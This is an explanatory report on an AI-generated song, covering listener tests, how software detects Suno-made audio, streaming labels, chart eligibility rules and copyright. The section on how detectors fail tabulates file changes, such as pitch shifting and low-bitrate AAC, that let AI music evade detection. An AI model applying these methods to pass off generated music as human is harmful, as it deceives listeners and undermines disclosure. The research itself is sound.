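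Even people with formal musical training may be unable to recognize AI-generated music. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* reports a blind test of people with at least three years of conservatory-level training. They did essentially no better than guessing on the AI-generated excerpts, and they misattributed most of the human ones. The AI-generated excerpts came from a small system that imitates a personal style, so the result may not apply to Suno.

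People can also hear a difference and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), listeners who heard unlabeled pieces correctly identified which were AI and which were human 56.9% of the time for upbeat music, but only 13.7% of the time for calm music. For the calm music, 80.4% took the human piece for AI and 76.5% took the AI piece for human. The test appears to have been small, since the percentages fit a group of 51 people. Some listeners treated small flaws as a sign of a human performer. The chokes that Bette Midler noticed in IngaRose's voice could have made listeners think the singer was human, too.

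### Would an AI label have put buyers off?

In Deezer's survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening, but 66% said they would listen at least once out of curiosity. Experiments in which everyone hears the same recordings and only the label changes are better evidence of how people react than this survey.

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) divided 178 people into three groups. Each person rated 18 instrumental clips from a set of 76, all made with Suno or a rival, Stable Audio. The groups differed only in what the researchers told them about the music.

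| What listeners were told | Average liking, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The clips come from film soundtracks | 3.18 |
| AI composed the clips | 2.88 |
| Some clips are human and some are AI; guess which | 2.87 |

Suspicion seems to have lowered the ratings as much as a label did. But once the researchers adjusted for attitudes to AI, personality and musical tastes, the gap between the soundtrack and AI groups shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. The label may still have affected ratings, because the 95% confidence interval (−0.02 to 0.43) includes the original gap. The researchers also measured attitudes to AI after participants heard the music, so the label could have influenced those answers.

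Labels may affect what listeners imagine as well as how much they like a song. In an experiment reported in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, people imagined fewer and less engaging stories when they believed that AI had composed the music, whether or not it had. This could matter for IngaRose, whose profile advertised "Real stories" and whose songs invite listeners to imagine the singer's life.

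The effect may also depend on the genre. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of such experiments, describes one in which an AI label lowered ratings of human-sounding classical music but had no consistent effect on electronic music. R&B is probably closer to classical, because people expect a human singer. However, Stammer and colleagues found no difference between genres, using clips without vocals. Their listeners rated soul among the most human-sounding of the 15 styles, which may be a small advantage for an invented soul singer.

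An AI label on iTunes would probably have reduced sales of "Celebrate Me," but the size of the drop is hard to estimate because none of these experiments asked people to spend money. Some people might even have bought the song because the label made them curious.

### How software recognises a generated song

The decoder, the part of a song generator that turns compact codes into sound, often leaves a regular pattern that detection software can find. Many decoders work in stages, and each stage lengthens a sequence of numbers by inserting zeros and then smoothing the result.

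If a stage has to double the length of the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1, inserting zeros gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The constant sequence now rises and falls at every step, which adds a high-pitched tone. Smoothing weakens the tone but usually doesn't remove it completely.

Deezer's researchers worked out where these tones appear in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). If a stage receives f numbers per second, it can leave peaks in the frequency spectrum at:

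0, f, 2f, 3f, … up to half the new number of values per second

A stage that makes a sequence eight times longer therefore leaves five peaks, and later stages copy the earlier peaks. EnCodec, the codec that Suno used in Bark, has four stages that multiply the sequence's length by 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in total. It starts from 75 frames a second, so peaks can appear every 75 hertz from 0 to 12,000 hertz, for up to 161 peaks.

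The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on the music used to train it. The researchers trained the same decoder four times, using three music collections and two random starting points for one of them, and the peaks appeared in the same places every time.

A simple classifier can then look for the pattern:

1. It averages the spectrum over the track, which blurs the changing melody but keeps the fixed peaks.
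2. It subtracts the smooth background so that the peaks stand out.
3. It keeps a band with relatively little melody, such as 5,000 to 16,000 hertz.
4. It multiplies the height of the spectrum at each frequency by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability.

The last step is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method:

probability of AI = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁ is the height at the first frequency, w₁ is its weight, and b sets the threshold. Frequencies where the decoder leaves peaks get positive weights.

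This classifier has about 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 20 million in a transformer built for the same purpose. It recognised every test song from Suno's version 3.5 as AI-generated. It did the same for all the songs from version 3 and 99.9% of those from version 2, although its training data included neither of those earlier versions. It correctly identified 99.97% of human songs as human-made.

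The method still works on newer Suno songs. For *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 songs from Suno v5 and 5,000 human ones. Both the earlier classifier and their own were nearly perfect on unaltered files. "Celebrate Me" probably came from Suno v5 or earlier, so a detector of this kind would very likely have identified it as AI-generated. There is no known published test of the song itself.

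### How detectors fail

*AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) describes an earlier Deezer detector that was 99.8% accurate. The researchers developed it using 25,000 human tracks and copies of those tracks passed through AI codecs. Because both versions contained the same music, the detector couldn't succeed by learning that AI songs are more often pop. However, small changes to a file can hide the pattern that detectors look for.

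They then altered the test files in ways an ordinary user could. The table gives the results for music that had passed through EnCodec at the highest quality they tested.

| Change to the file | AI copies detected | Human tracks correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Added reverb | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| Different speed, same pitch | 72.5% | 99.4% |
| Added white noise | 23.0% | 99.9% |
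| Low-quality MP3 | 7.0% | 99.3% |
| Pitch shifted by up to two semitones | 1.2% | 99.4% |
| Low-quality AAC | 0.8% | 99.7% |

The detector seems to label a track as human-made unless it finds familiar traces of AI generation. The changes therefore made it miss AI music but rarely made it label human music as AI-generated. iTunes also sells AAC files, but at four times the bitrate used in this test, so the loss in accuracy would probably be smaller.

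None of these tests covers re-recording, such as playing a song through a speaker and capturing it with a microphone, which would add both room echo and noise. The reverb result is reassuring, but the noise result suggests that a re-recorded song could easily escape detection.

Commercial detectors have similar problems. *The AI music arms race* (2025) found that converting a file to 22,050 measurements a second, half the CD rate, was enough to fool one.

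Changing a song's speed, as many TikTok users do, also moves the peaks. After random changes to between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original speed, the simple classifier detected fewer than 1% of Suno v5 songs, based on scores published by Dugelay and colleagues. Their solution uses a logarithmic frequency scale. Playing a song 10% faster multiplies every frequency by 1.1, which moves every peak the same distance on that scale, log 1.1. The software can therefore slide a stored pattern along the scale until it fits.

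This version detected about 98% of the speed-changed songs after training on similar examples, but only about 16% of the pitch-shifted ones. Its scores for pitch-shifted songs were still mostly higher than for human songs, so a lower threshold would detect more of them.

Detectors can also miss songs from new generators. The simple classifier found only 39.83% of songs from a version of Udio, Suno's main rival, that was not in its training data. Afchar and colleagues found that detectors trained on one family of decoders almost always missed the others. Retraining can fix this, but only after someone notices the new generator and collects examples. Suno released version 6 in September 2026, so anyone running a detector would have had to check whether it still worked.

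### How many human songs would a detector mislabel?

Even a very small error rate affects many musicians when a service checks every upload. In April 2026, Deezer was receiving about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of all new music. That implies about 170,000 new tracks a day, about 95,000 of them not fully AI-generated. The first two rates below come from Deezer's research on the simple classifier, and the third is an example of a less accurate detector.

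| Human songs wrongly flagged | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 29 | about 10,000 |
| 0.13% | about 120 | about 45,000 |
| 1% | about 950 | about 350,000 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.13%, almost every flag on a new upload would still be correct, because so many uploads are AI-generated. But if an older catalog had 10,000 songs and only 100 were AI-generated, the detector would flag those 100 and about 13 of the 9,900 human songs, so more than one flag in ten would be wrong.

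Deezer's live system may be better or worse than these research versions. Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, recommend that a person review the evidence before a service acts on it, because a false accusation can do lasting harm to a musician. They also warn that a yes-or-no answer can be unfair to songs that mix human and AI work.

### Declaration or detection?

Some streaming services rely on labels and distributors to declare AI music, while others look for it themselves.

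| Service | Who decides | What listeners see |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | Label or distributor | "Made With AI" labels, promised for late 2026 |
| Spotify (songs) | Artist, through a label or distributor | AI credits, in testing since April 2026 |
| Spotify (artist profiles) | Partly Spotify's own review | "AI Persona" badge, announced in August 2026 |
| Deezer | Deezer's detection software | Tags since June 2025 |
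| Qobuz | Its own detection system, announced in February 2026 | Tags |
| TIDAL | TIDAL, under a policy from June 2026 | Tags on fully AI-generated tracks |

A label can declare facts about a song that nobody can hear. It could tell Apple, for example, that AI made the recording of "Celebrate Me" but not its lyrics. Deezer's software examines only the sound, so it would probably tag the song as fully AI-generated even if Ingrid wrote every word. But declaration depends on labels being honest, and Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* found no visible enforcement or cross-checking when Apple's system began.

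On 20 August, Apple told labels and distributors that they would have to tag any music in which AI created a "material portion". Tagging had been optional, according to The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs*. Apple hasn't given a percentage for "material", according to the music distributor RouteNote (2026), but an AI lead vocal would surely count, so the rule would cover "Celebrate Me".

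RouteNote also reported that Apple has its own technology for identifying AI tracks, but Apple doesn't use it to decide which songs get these labels. It's unclear whether the labels had appeared by early December. Apple's message to the industry mentioned only Apple Music users, so people who buy downloads from iTunes might not see the labels.

Spotify's "AI Persona" badge could apply to IngaRose more directly. Carman (2026) reported the plan on 11 August in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*. Spotify said it would review profiles itself and look for photorealistic AI-generated identities, a description that fits IngaRose's pictures. But the badge marks the artist's profile, not the song, so people who hear the song in a playlist could easily miss it.

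On 14 October, Li (2026) reported in *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen* that YouTube Music was adding an AI label to the player itself. Listeners are more likely to notice it there.

### The industry's two labels and the law

In July 2026, IFPI and the RIAA, which represents US record companies, proposed two labels for all streaming services:

- **AI-generated** covers tracks made entirely by AI and tracks with an AI lead vocal or key instrumental part.
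- **AI-assisted** covers tracks made mostly by people who used AI for some elements.

"Celebrate Me" belongs in the first group because of its voice, whoever wrote the lyrics.

The scheme has wide support, including from the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. But artists, record companies and distributors apply the labels themselves, and IFPI (2026) describes the labels as voluntary. As with Apple's tags, someone who wants to pass off an AI singer as human can leave the label off.

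The clearest legal duty is in the European Union, where the AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output since 2 August 2026. Services already on the market, including Suno, had until 2 December, according to Music Business Worldwide. The requirement came too late for "Celebrate Me", and it applies to Suno, not to the person who releases a song. Buyers can't see or hear the marks, so a store would have to read them and display a label.

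Suno said on 6 August that it would add watermarks and fingerprinting "in the coming weeks". If those marks survive editing and conversion, stores could identify new Suno songs without relying on uploaders' honesty or on traces the decoder leaves by accident. It's unclear whether Suno met the December deadline.

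## Would official charts accept the song now?

"Celebrate Me" would now be ineligible for Australia's official charts and the charts that IFPI runs in 28 other countries, because software generated its lead vocal. Billboard and the company behind the UK charts have no known rule like this, so they would probably still count the song. An official chart is a national ranking that the country's record industry runs or recognises, with written eligibility rules. The new rules don't apply to the iTunes chart, which is a shop's own ranking.

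### From Sweden to Australia

Chart compilers kept an AI song out in 2025, but they did so on legal grounds and didn't have to decide how much of it AI had made. That November, the Official Charts Company, which compiles the UK charts, suspended "I Run" by the duo HAVEN after rights holders sent takedown notices to streaming services. The company's policy excludes music "believed to potentially be infringing", according to The Music. Billboard also withheld the song, citing "dozens" of notices, according to Complex. Many listeners suspected that the vocals were an AI imitation of the British singer Jorja Smith. HAVEN said that they had transformed the voice of one of their own members and hadn't used Smith's as a reference.

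Sweden's chart compilers did have to decide whether to accept a song made with AI. In January 2026, a folk-pop song called "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine") topped Spotify's Swedish rankings under the name Jacub, an AI artist, as Milmo (2026) reported in *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden’s official charts*. IFPI's Swedish branch kept it off the national chart, Sverigetopplistan, because it considered the song mainly AI-generated. Jacub's makers replied that a team of human songwriters and producers had created it, according to Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). A song that is partly AI-generated may also be mainly AI-generated, so a compiler has to judge how much of it AI made.

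Australia's test case was a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" by Josh Fawaz, a DJ and producer from Queensland. It reached number two in May on a top 20 limited to Australian acts, but peaked at 67 on the main Australian singles chart. It still drew 48 million Spotify streams and reached number one on the dance singles chart, according to Novara Media's *AI-Generated Songs Banned From Music Charts in Australia*. Information Age's *ARIA bans AI generated music from Australian charts* reported that in late August it stood 14 places above a new song by Madonna and Kylie Minogue on a chart of Australian dance singles. By then, Fawaz had changed the credits to disclose that AI had produced the vocals and drums.

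On 29 July, eleven record companies, including Universal, Sony and Warner, proposed international principles for AI recordings on charts. IFPI adopted the principles the next day and applied them to the charts it manages. On 25 August, the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA, 2026) announced its own version, which took effect with the chart dated 31 August. ARIA later told CBC News that Fawaz's cover didn't qualify, "based on information provided by the artist", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*.

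### IFPI's six conditions

Under IFPI's principles, a chart must leave out an AI recording if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of six conditions. The table applies these conditions to "Celebrate Me".

| Condition | Result for "Celebrate Me" | Does the answer depend on unknown facts? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI software is "properly authorised and lawful" | Doubtful: Suno has a deal with Warner, but Universal and Sony were still suing it in July | Partly, because IFPI doesn't define "authorised" |
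| The recording is "substantially human made" | Fails, because of the AI lead vocal | Barely |
| It raises no concerns about manipulation | Probably passes | Yes; nobody has published the purchase records |
| It complies with the law, including copyright and personality rights | No known complaint about this song | Yes; a rights holder could still make one |
| Its release doesn't breach the software's terms | Unknown | Yes; it depends on the maker's account with Suno |
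| Streaming services tell listeners about the AI, as laws or industry standards require | Unknown | Yes; nobody has published the song's tags |

A recording must meet all six, so the AI vocal alone is enough to exclude the song. ARIA says in its published answers to common questions that an AI-generated lead vocal makes a track ineligible, "the same as any key instrumental component of a song", as Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts* reported. Human lyrics make no difference, because ARIA uses the industry's labelling standard for this test, and that standard doesn't cover lyrics or composition (ARIA, 2026).

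The result could be different if a person had sung "Celebrate Me" and Suno had only altered the voice, as HAVEN said happened with "I Run". ARIA's examples don't settle that case. But no human singer is known to have recorded this song.

The phrase "reason to believe" matters most where the answers are unknown. A compiler doesn't need proof that a song has failed a condition, and IFPI hasn't explained how much suspicion is enough. Even Friedman's unsupported "iTunes Gamed Again" headline might count as a reason to suspect manipulation. A cautious compiler would ask for sales records first, but a strict one could leave out almost any AI song that rose quickly.

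The condition about authorised software is also hard to apply. Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) pointed out that artists would have to list every AI tool they had used, and compilers would need a list of acceptable ones. Suno would be hard to classify because IFPI hasn't said whether a deal with one major record company is enough while two others are in court.

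Disclosure can't make the song eligible either. If Myers Music correctly labelled it as AI-generated, that would help it meet the disclosure condition but also confirm that it fails the condition that it be human-made. IngaRose's Instagram credit to Suno also gives chart compilers a good reason to exclude it. They would find it harder to identify an AI-generated song if its makers never mentioned the software.

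### How Australia applies the rule

ARIA's charts code, revised in August (ARIA, 2026), excludes recordings in which AI generated everything or "the primary portion of the creative elements". Recordings with a human lead singer and AI backing vocals are still eligible, as are tracks that use AI drum machines or use AI for mastering or separating stems. According to Information Age, ARIA explains in its answers to common questions that "substantially human made" means human creative input is "the primary driver of the work".

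ARIA left out the condition about authorised software, at least for now, because licensing between music and AI companies is still "a rapidly developing area". McGuirk (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*, that eligible music must come from legal AI services. But the charts code has no separate condition about software, only a general one about obeying the law, including copyright law. ARIA does require authorised software for its annual awards, which may explain the confusion.

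The omission could matter to people who use Suno for smaller parts of a song. A track with a human lead singer and instrumentalists but backing vocals from Suno could qualify in Australia. The same track might fail in Brazil, where IFPI applies all six conditions, because it used Suno.

ARIA's main charts also include a song only if its label or distributor has asked ARIA in writing to track it, and earlier sales don't count. Nobody has reported such a request from Myers Music for "Celebrate Me." If a customer buys several copies in one transaction, ARIA counts only one whenever it can. It also checks unusual sales patterns and excludes sales that nobody can explain.

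If ARIA finds a song ineligible, it can remove the song from past and future charts and ask for a number one award back. The artist can send evidence and appeal, first to ARIA's chart committee and then to its board. If IngaRose appealed, Ingrid, or whoever made the song, would probably have to come forward with drafts or session files. Those could show that a person wrote the words, but the vocal would still be AI-generated.

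### The countries where the song led iTunes

Press reports put "Celebrate Me" at number one on iTunes in five countries. Only two of them are on IFPI's list of 30 July.

| Country | Main singles chart | On IFPI's list? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Billboard Hot 100 | No |
| United Kingdom | Official Singles Chart | No |
| Canada | Billboard Canadian Hot 100 | No |
| France | SNEP charts | Yes, in preparation |
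| New Zealand | Official Aotearoa Music Charts | Yes, in preparation |

IFPI had already applied the principles to its own charts, in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa, Southeast Asia and South Africa. They were still "in preparation" in France, New Zealand and 22 other countries, including Australia, where IFPI was working with national record-industry bodies. ARIA later published a rule, but no start date has been found for France or New Zealand. The song would probably be ineligible in both countries once their charts adopt the principles, though national versions can differ, as ARIA's did.

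IFPI hasn't explained why the other three countries are missing. The charts' ownership is a likely reason. Billboard is a magazine, so the record industry can't instruct it to change its charts. The BPI, the British record labels' trade body, and a retailers' association each own half of the Official Charts Company, according to Creative Industries News. The labels would presumably need the retailers' agreement to change the British rules.

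The compilers of official charts have no power over the iTunes chart, because it is Apple's ranking of sales in its own store. Similarly, Jacub's song stayed on Spotify's charts after Sweden's official chart excluded it.

So the July and August reforms would not have prevented the April headlines. "Tell Me, How is Heaven?" reached number one on iTunes on 2 November, more than three months after IFPI adopted its principles.

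### Billboard, Britain and Luminate in December 2026

Billboard promised on 25 August to identify the AI songs on its charts and in its articles. It didn't promise to exclude them, as Music Business Worldwide noted, and no exclusion rule is known to have followed. Its past practice also suggests it would count "Celebrate Me". "Walk My Walk" led a Billboard download chart in 2025, and Fawaz's "Like a Prayer" reached number four on Hot Dance/Electronic Songs in June 2026. Billboard reserves the right to withhold songs over legal disputes, as it did with "I Run", but nobody is known to have sent a takedown notice about "Celebrate Me".

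Some critics want Billboard to go further. In a Bloomberg Opinion column in May, the culture journalist Peter A. Berry (2026) suggested a separate chart for AI music and argued that Billboard shouldn't hesitate to exclude AI songs from its other charts.

The British position is similar, though less well documented. On 22 August, news.baeke.info (2026), a news digest, reported that neither Billboard nor the Official Charts Company had said it would adopt the new principles. A digest is weak evidence that neither had done so, but no later British rule has come to light. Fawaz's cover reached number 63 on the main UK singles chart, and Eddie Dalton reached number two on the sales chart, so an AI voice evidently did not disqualify a song at the time. The rules could still change, because the BPI has been pressing for action on AI music. Novara Media reported that the BPI asked the government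 in May to make AI labels compulsory.

Luminate, which supplies Billboard's data, is building the tool that an American chart rule on AI songs would probably need. On 25 August, Luminate (2026) announced that CONNECT, its data service for the music industry, could flag AI songs and artists. One system picks out likely cases, and audio matching then confirms them. Luminate had identified thousands of AI items, but customers couldn't yet see the labels. Luminate promised to release the labels "in the coming months", and it's unclear whether it had by early December.

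Luminate defines "AI Generated" as a fully AI-created track. Its announcement gives Xania Monet's "How Was I Supposed to Know?" as an example, although Telisha Jones says she wrote Monet's lyrics. Human lyrics therefore don't appear to rule out the label, and "Celebrate Me" would probably get it too.

Luminate might take longer to find "Celebrate Me", though, because it gives priority to heavily streamed songs, and this one was much stronger in downloads than in streams. A missing label wouldn't mean that Luminate considered the song human-made, because the company hasn't checked its whole database. Luminate also hasn't said whether the labels will affect chart eligibility.

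### Should charts report sales or celebrate musicians?

IFPI's chief executive, Victoria Oakley, argued in July that official charts "do more than just track sales; they celebrate human artistry and endeavour". Her argument has some merit, because an AI song that enters a top 40 pushes a human one out. A high position is useful publicity, and in Australia a number one comes with an award. A record-industry body has no obvious duty to give that publicity or award to a singer who doesn't exist.

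But compilers have usually described their purpose as measuring popularity. ARIA's code says its charts aim to "accurately report on music consumption in Australia". The Official Charts Company's *Official UK Album Chart Rules* (2023) similarly promise an accurate reflection of each recording's popularity, based on genuine transactions. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, tried to keep both aims, saying that the charts would "always remain a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes" while announcing a rule that would remove one of the year's most popular Australian recordings from them. The charts can't fully measure what Australia consumes if they leave out a recording that popular.

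Official charts have always left out some sales, and defenders of the rule could cite this as precedent, but the human-made condition has a different effect. ARIA, for example, doesn't count free copies and restricts albums bundled with T-shirts or concert tickets. These exclusions make a chart a better measure of demand, because someone who gets an album with a ticket may not have wanted the album. IFPI's condition about manipulation has the same purpose. The human-made condition removes purchases by people who did want the song. A chart with that condition measures the popularity of eligible music, and its publisher should say so.

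Labelling AI songs on the chart and reserving the awards for human musicians would address most of Oakley's concern without hiding what people bought. It wouldn't satisfy musicians who object to losing chart places to AI songs. Berry's idea of a separate chart would free those places, but it would make AI songs harder to compare with other songs.

The companies behind the principles have a financial interest in them, because they compete with AI acts for chart places and sell licences to AI companies. A rule that only licensed software can produce a hit makes those licences more valuable. According to Complete Music Update, only a small minority of AI music platforms are fully licensed, and the major companies would like AI songs to stay inside the platform where users made them. IFPI's condition about the software's terms would help enforce that restriction. Many chart compilers belong to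 record-industry trade groups or have record companies as clients, so they have little incentive to resist the principles.

Musicians have their own reasons to support the proposal, apart from any commercial motive behind it. McGuirk reported that Alexis Weaver, a composer who teaches at the Sydney Conservatorium of Music, called ARIA's decision a "wonderful step forward". But the human-made condition is easier to defend on artistic grounds than the licensing one, since a listener can't hear whether software had a licence. ARIA's narrower rule better fits the stated aim of celebrating human work.

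"Substantially human made" is also a vague test. Steve Canfield, a former composer who wrote the Hypebot article, argues that the industry chose to label recordings because software can check recordings but not songwriting. Yet the chart principles don't limit the phrase to the performance, and Jacub's makers pointed to their human songwriters when they defended their song. Australia's position on songwriting isn't clear either. The labelling standard ARIA applies leaves out composition, but McGuirk quotes an ARIA statement that people must have both written and performed the song.

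Catherine Strong, a sociologist at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that ARIA's enforcement relies on self-reporting and that it might be hard to show that a song had crossed some threshold of AI use. Fawaz's cover was an easy case because he had disclosed the AI vocals himself.

The ban on AI lead vocals is the clearest part of the test, but it can produce odd results. "Celebrate Me" fails because its lead vocal is AI-generated, although a person may well have written all the lyrics. If a chatbot wrote a song and people sang and played it, the industry's labelling standard wouldn't require a label.

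The song could qualify if people re-recorded it, which is close to the request made on the IngaRose profile in April. A human singer could replace the AI voice, much as HAVEN planned a new version of "I Run" with the vocalist Kaitlin Aragon. Replacing only the voice probably wouldn't be enough, because an AI-generated key instrumental part also disqualifies a track in Australia, so musicians would have to play the main instruments too. Under the labelling standard, they could keep the melody unchanged, even if Suno composed it.

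## Who owns the song, and was the software lawfully trained?

In the United States, whoever wrote the lyrics of "Celebrate Me" probably owns the copyright in them, but the rest of the song may belong to nobody. No American court has decided whether Suno trained its software lawfully. A German court ruled in July 2026 that Suno had not, but the judgment wasn't final.

### The lyrics, the music and the recording

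Copyright can cover a song's lyrics, its musical composition (the melody and harmony) and its sound recording. These often have different owners. Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You", for example, but Whitney Houston's record company owns Houston's recording of it.

American copyright requires a human author, and the leading case about AI is Thaler v. Perlmutter. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture and named his software as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, four weeks before "Celebrate Me" came out.

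The Supreme Court didn't endorse the ruling against Thaler by declining to review it, so Musicologize's *You Wrote the Lyrics and the AI Wrote the Music. Now What?* slightly overstates the point when it says the question is settled unless Congress changes the law. Thaler had also told the Copyright Office that the software made the picture on its own, so the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute to a work made partly by software.

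In a January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Copyright Office concluded that writing prompts doesn't make someone the author of the result, even if they revise the prompts many times, because they have too little control over what the software produces. But people who mix their own work with AI material keep the copyright in their work if it is still perceptible in the output. They can also gain copyright in their creative choices when they select, arrange or alter AI material. *Can I Copyright a Song I Made with AI?* (McBrearty, 2026) likewise explains that people own the parts they created themselves.

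In one of the office's examples, an artist made a drawing by hand and fed it into an image generator. The office registered the parts of the drawing still visible in the final picture. By the same reasoning, a songwriter who hummed a tune into Suno could own that tune if listeners can still hear it in the finished song.

The table applies these rules to "Celebrate Me", assuming that a person wrote the lyrics and Suno generated the voice.

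| Part | Is there a US copyright? | What could a competitor copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | Yes, and it belongs to the writer | The theme, but not the words |
| Melody and harmony | Probably not, unless the writer supplied the tune | The tune, if Suno composed it |
| Voice and backing on the recording | Probably not | The backing, but not a vocal that includes the lyrics |
| Human editing of the stems | Possibly, if the choices were creative | The stems, in a different arrangement |

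On an ordinary record, the singer and producer contribute the human authorship. If Suno generated both the singing and the playing, human authorship could come only from later editing. The phrase "refined using Suno" on the IngaRose profile suggests that the software did much of that editing too, which would weaken any claim of authorship.

A rival label could buy the song for a dollar, remove the vocal with stem-splitting software and have its own singer perform new words over the backing. If Suno composed and produced that backing, the IngaRose project would probably have no copyright claim. Dynamoi's *Copyright Lyrics with AI Music?* reaches a similar conclusion about AI instrumentals. But a pirate who uploaded the complete track would also be copying the human-written lyrics, and the lyricist could sue. The lyrics therefore indirectly protect the whole recording as long as they stay in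 it.

The rival could also imitate IngaRose's voice. Copyright doesn't cover the sound of a voice, though some US states let real singers sue over imitations. Bette Midler, who attacked the song in August, won the best-known such case after a Ford advertisement in the 1980s used a soundalike. IngaRose isn't a person and has no such right, but if the software copied a real singer's voice, that singer might be able to sue.

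The owner of a song first published in the United States must also apply to register it before suing. The application must disclose any substantial AI material and exclude it from the copyright claim. Nobody has reported a registration for "Celebrate Me".

### Why the answer may differ in Britain

British law may protect the AI-generated music as well. When a computer-generated work has no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it as its author. Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*, a lawyer's guide for users, suggests that this could favour people who make songs with Suno, but notes that the provision is untested for modern AI music. A court would first have to decide whether the user who entered the lyrics or the company that built the model made the arrangements.

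British law may protect the recording more simply, because it gives the copyright in a sound recording to its producer and doesn't require the recording to be artistically original. A backing track that competitors could freely reuse in the United States might therefore have an owner in Britain. This could change, because the British government opened a consultation in December 2024 on abolishing the protection for computer-generated works.

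### What Suno gave a paying user in March 2026

Suno let subscribers sell their songs and took no share of the earnings, but it didn't promise them a copyright. Suno's *What rights do I have with a paid subscription?* lists streaming, film, television, video games and direct sales among the permitted uses. People on the free plan couldn't sell their songs. Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership* explains that subscribing later didn't give them the right to sell songs they had already made.

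It isn't known whether the maker of "Celebrate Me" had a paid Suno plan when they generated the song. If they used the free plan, selling the song broke Suno's terms unless the company made an exception. The cheapest paid plan costs about $10 a month, so anyone planning a commercial release had little reason to take that risk.

In November 2025, Suno told subscribers on its website that they owned their songs. By December, it was telling them there that they generally weren't the owners, "since the output was generated by Suno". Suno updated its guidance again in January, according to Jack Righteous' *What Suno's January 2026 Update Really Means for AI Music Creators*, so the December wording may no longer have been on the site by March.

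The terms of service matter more than the help pages because they are the contract. Darla (2026), in *Do You Own Suno AI Music?*, examined the November 2025 version, which probably still applied in March. Suno assigned to subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in their songs but did not guarantee that any copyright existed. If US law gives nobody a copyright in the generated recording, Suno had none to assign to the subscriber.

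The right to sell is still valuable because Suno can't demand a share of the income or object to a sale that follows its rules. But that right comes from an agreement between Suno and the user, which doesn't bind a competitor who copies the recording. A copyright owner could sue that competitor. Publishers similarly sell Shakespeare's plays without owning a copyright in them, and they can't stop other publishers from doing the same.

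*They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, from the British composers' organisation PCAM, calls Suno's assignment of copyright "legally meaningless in practice". That is fair for a fully generated song in the United States, but too broad for Britain, where section 9(3) might create a copyright for Suno to assign.

Lyrics are different from the rest of the song because the user supplies them. Suno's *Can I register my songs with my region's copyright office?* says that Americans who wrote their lyrics without help hold the copyright in the words and can register it. It doesn't guarantee that the Copyright Office will accept the rest of the song.

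According to Darla, anyone who entered lyrics into Suno granted the company a permanent licence to use them, including for training. Users also agreed to cover Suno's costs if somebody sued it over their songs. The company warned that another user might get the same or similar output, so a subscriber couldn't be sure of having a unique song.

Suno restricted subscribers' right to sell songs in September 2026. The right now covers only songs they download through approved channels within their monthly allowance, according to Terms.Law. The cheapest paid plan includes 20 downloads a month.

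### What the record companies allege

In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts, accusing the company of copying their recordings without permission to train a competing product. Warner settled in November 2025 and agreed to license its music to Suno, as TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership* reported. Universal and Sony continued their lawsuit.

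Suno has largely admitted the copying. In a court filing quoted in Can't Get Much Higher's *Who Owns AI-Generated Music?*, it said it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, including "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, and acknowledged that some presumably belonged to the record companies. In October 2026, Suno again admitted downloading training audio from YouTube with a program called YT-DLP, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

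So the main dispute is whether the law allowed that copying. Suno relies on fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider four factors:

- the purpose of the copying, including whether it produces something new
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work was copied
- the effect on the market for the original

Suno argues that it copied recordings as a step in a technical process that produces new songs. The company also argued in 2024 that "learning is not infringing", comparing its software to a kid who listens to rock music and then writes rock songs.

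The comparison is partly right. Nobody owns a genre, a common chord progression or the habit of singing slightly behind the beat, so a model that learned only such things would take nothing that copyright protects. But a kid can learn from the radio without copying anything, while Suno copied millions of files to train its software. Suno needs a legal justification for that copying, which the comparison doesn't provide. A kid also can't write millions of songs a day, which matters for the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market.

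Two federal judges in California considered similar arguments about books in 2025, William Alsup in a case against Anthropic and Vince Chhabria in a case against Meta. Both regarded AI training as a highly transformative use, which supports Suno's position. But Alsup didn't excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Chhabria suggested that AI companies could lose if their products flooded the market with competing works, even if none of those works was a copy.

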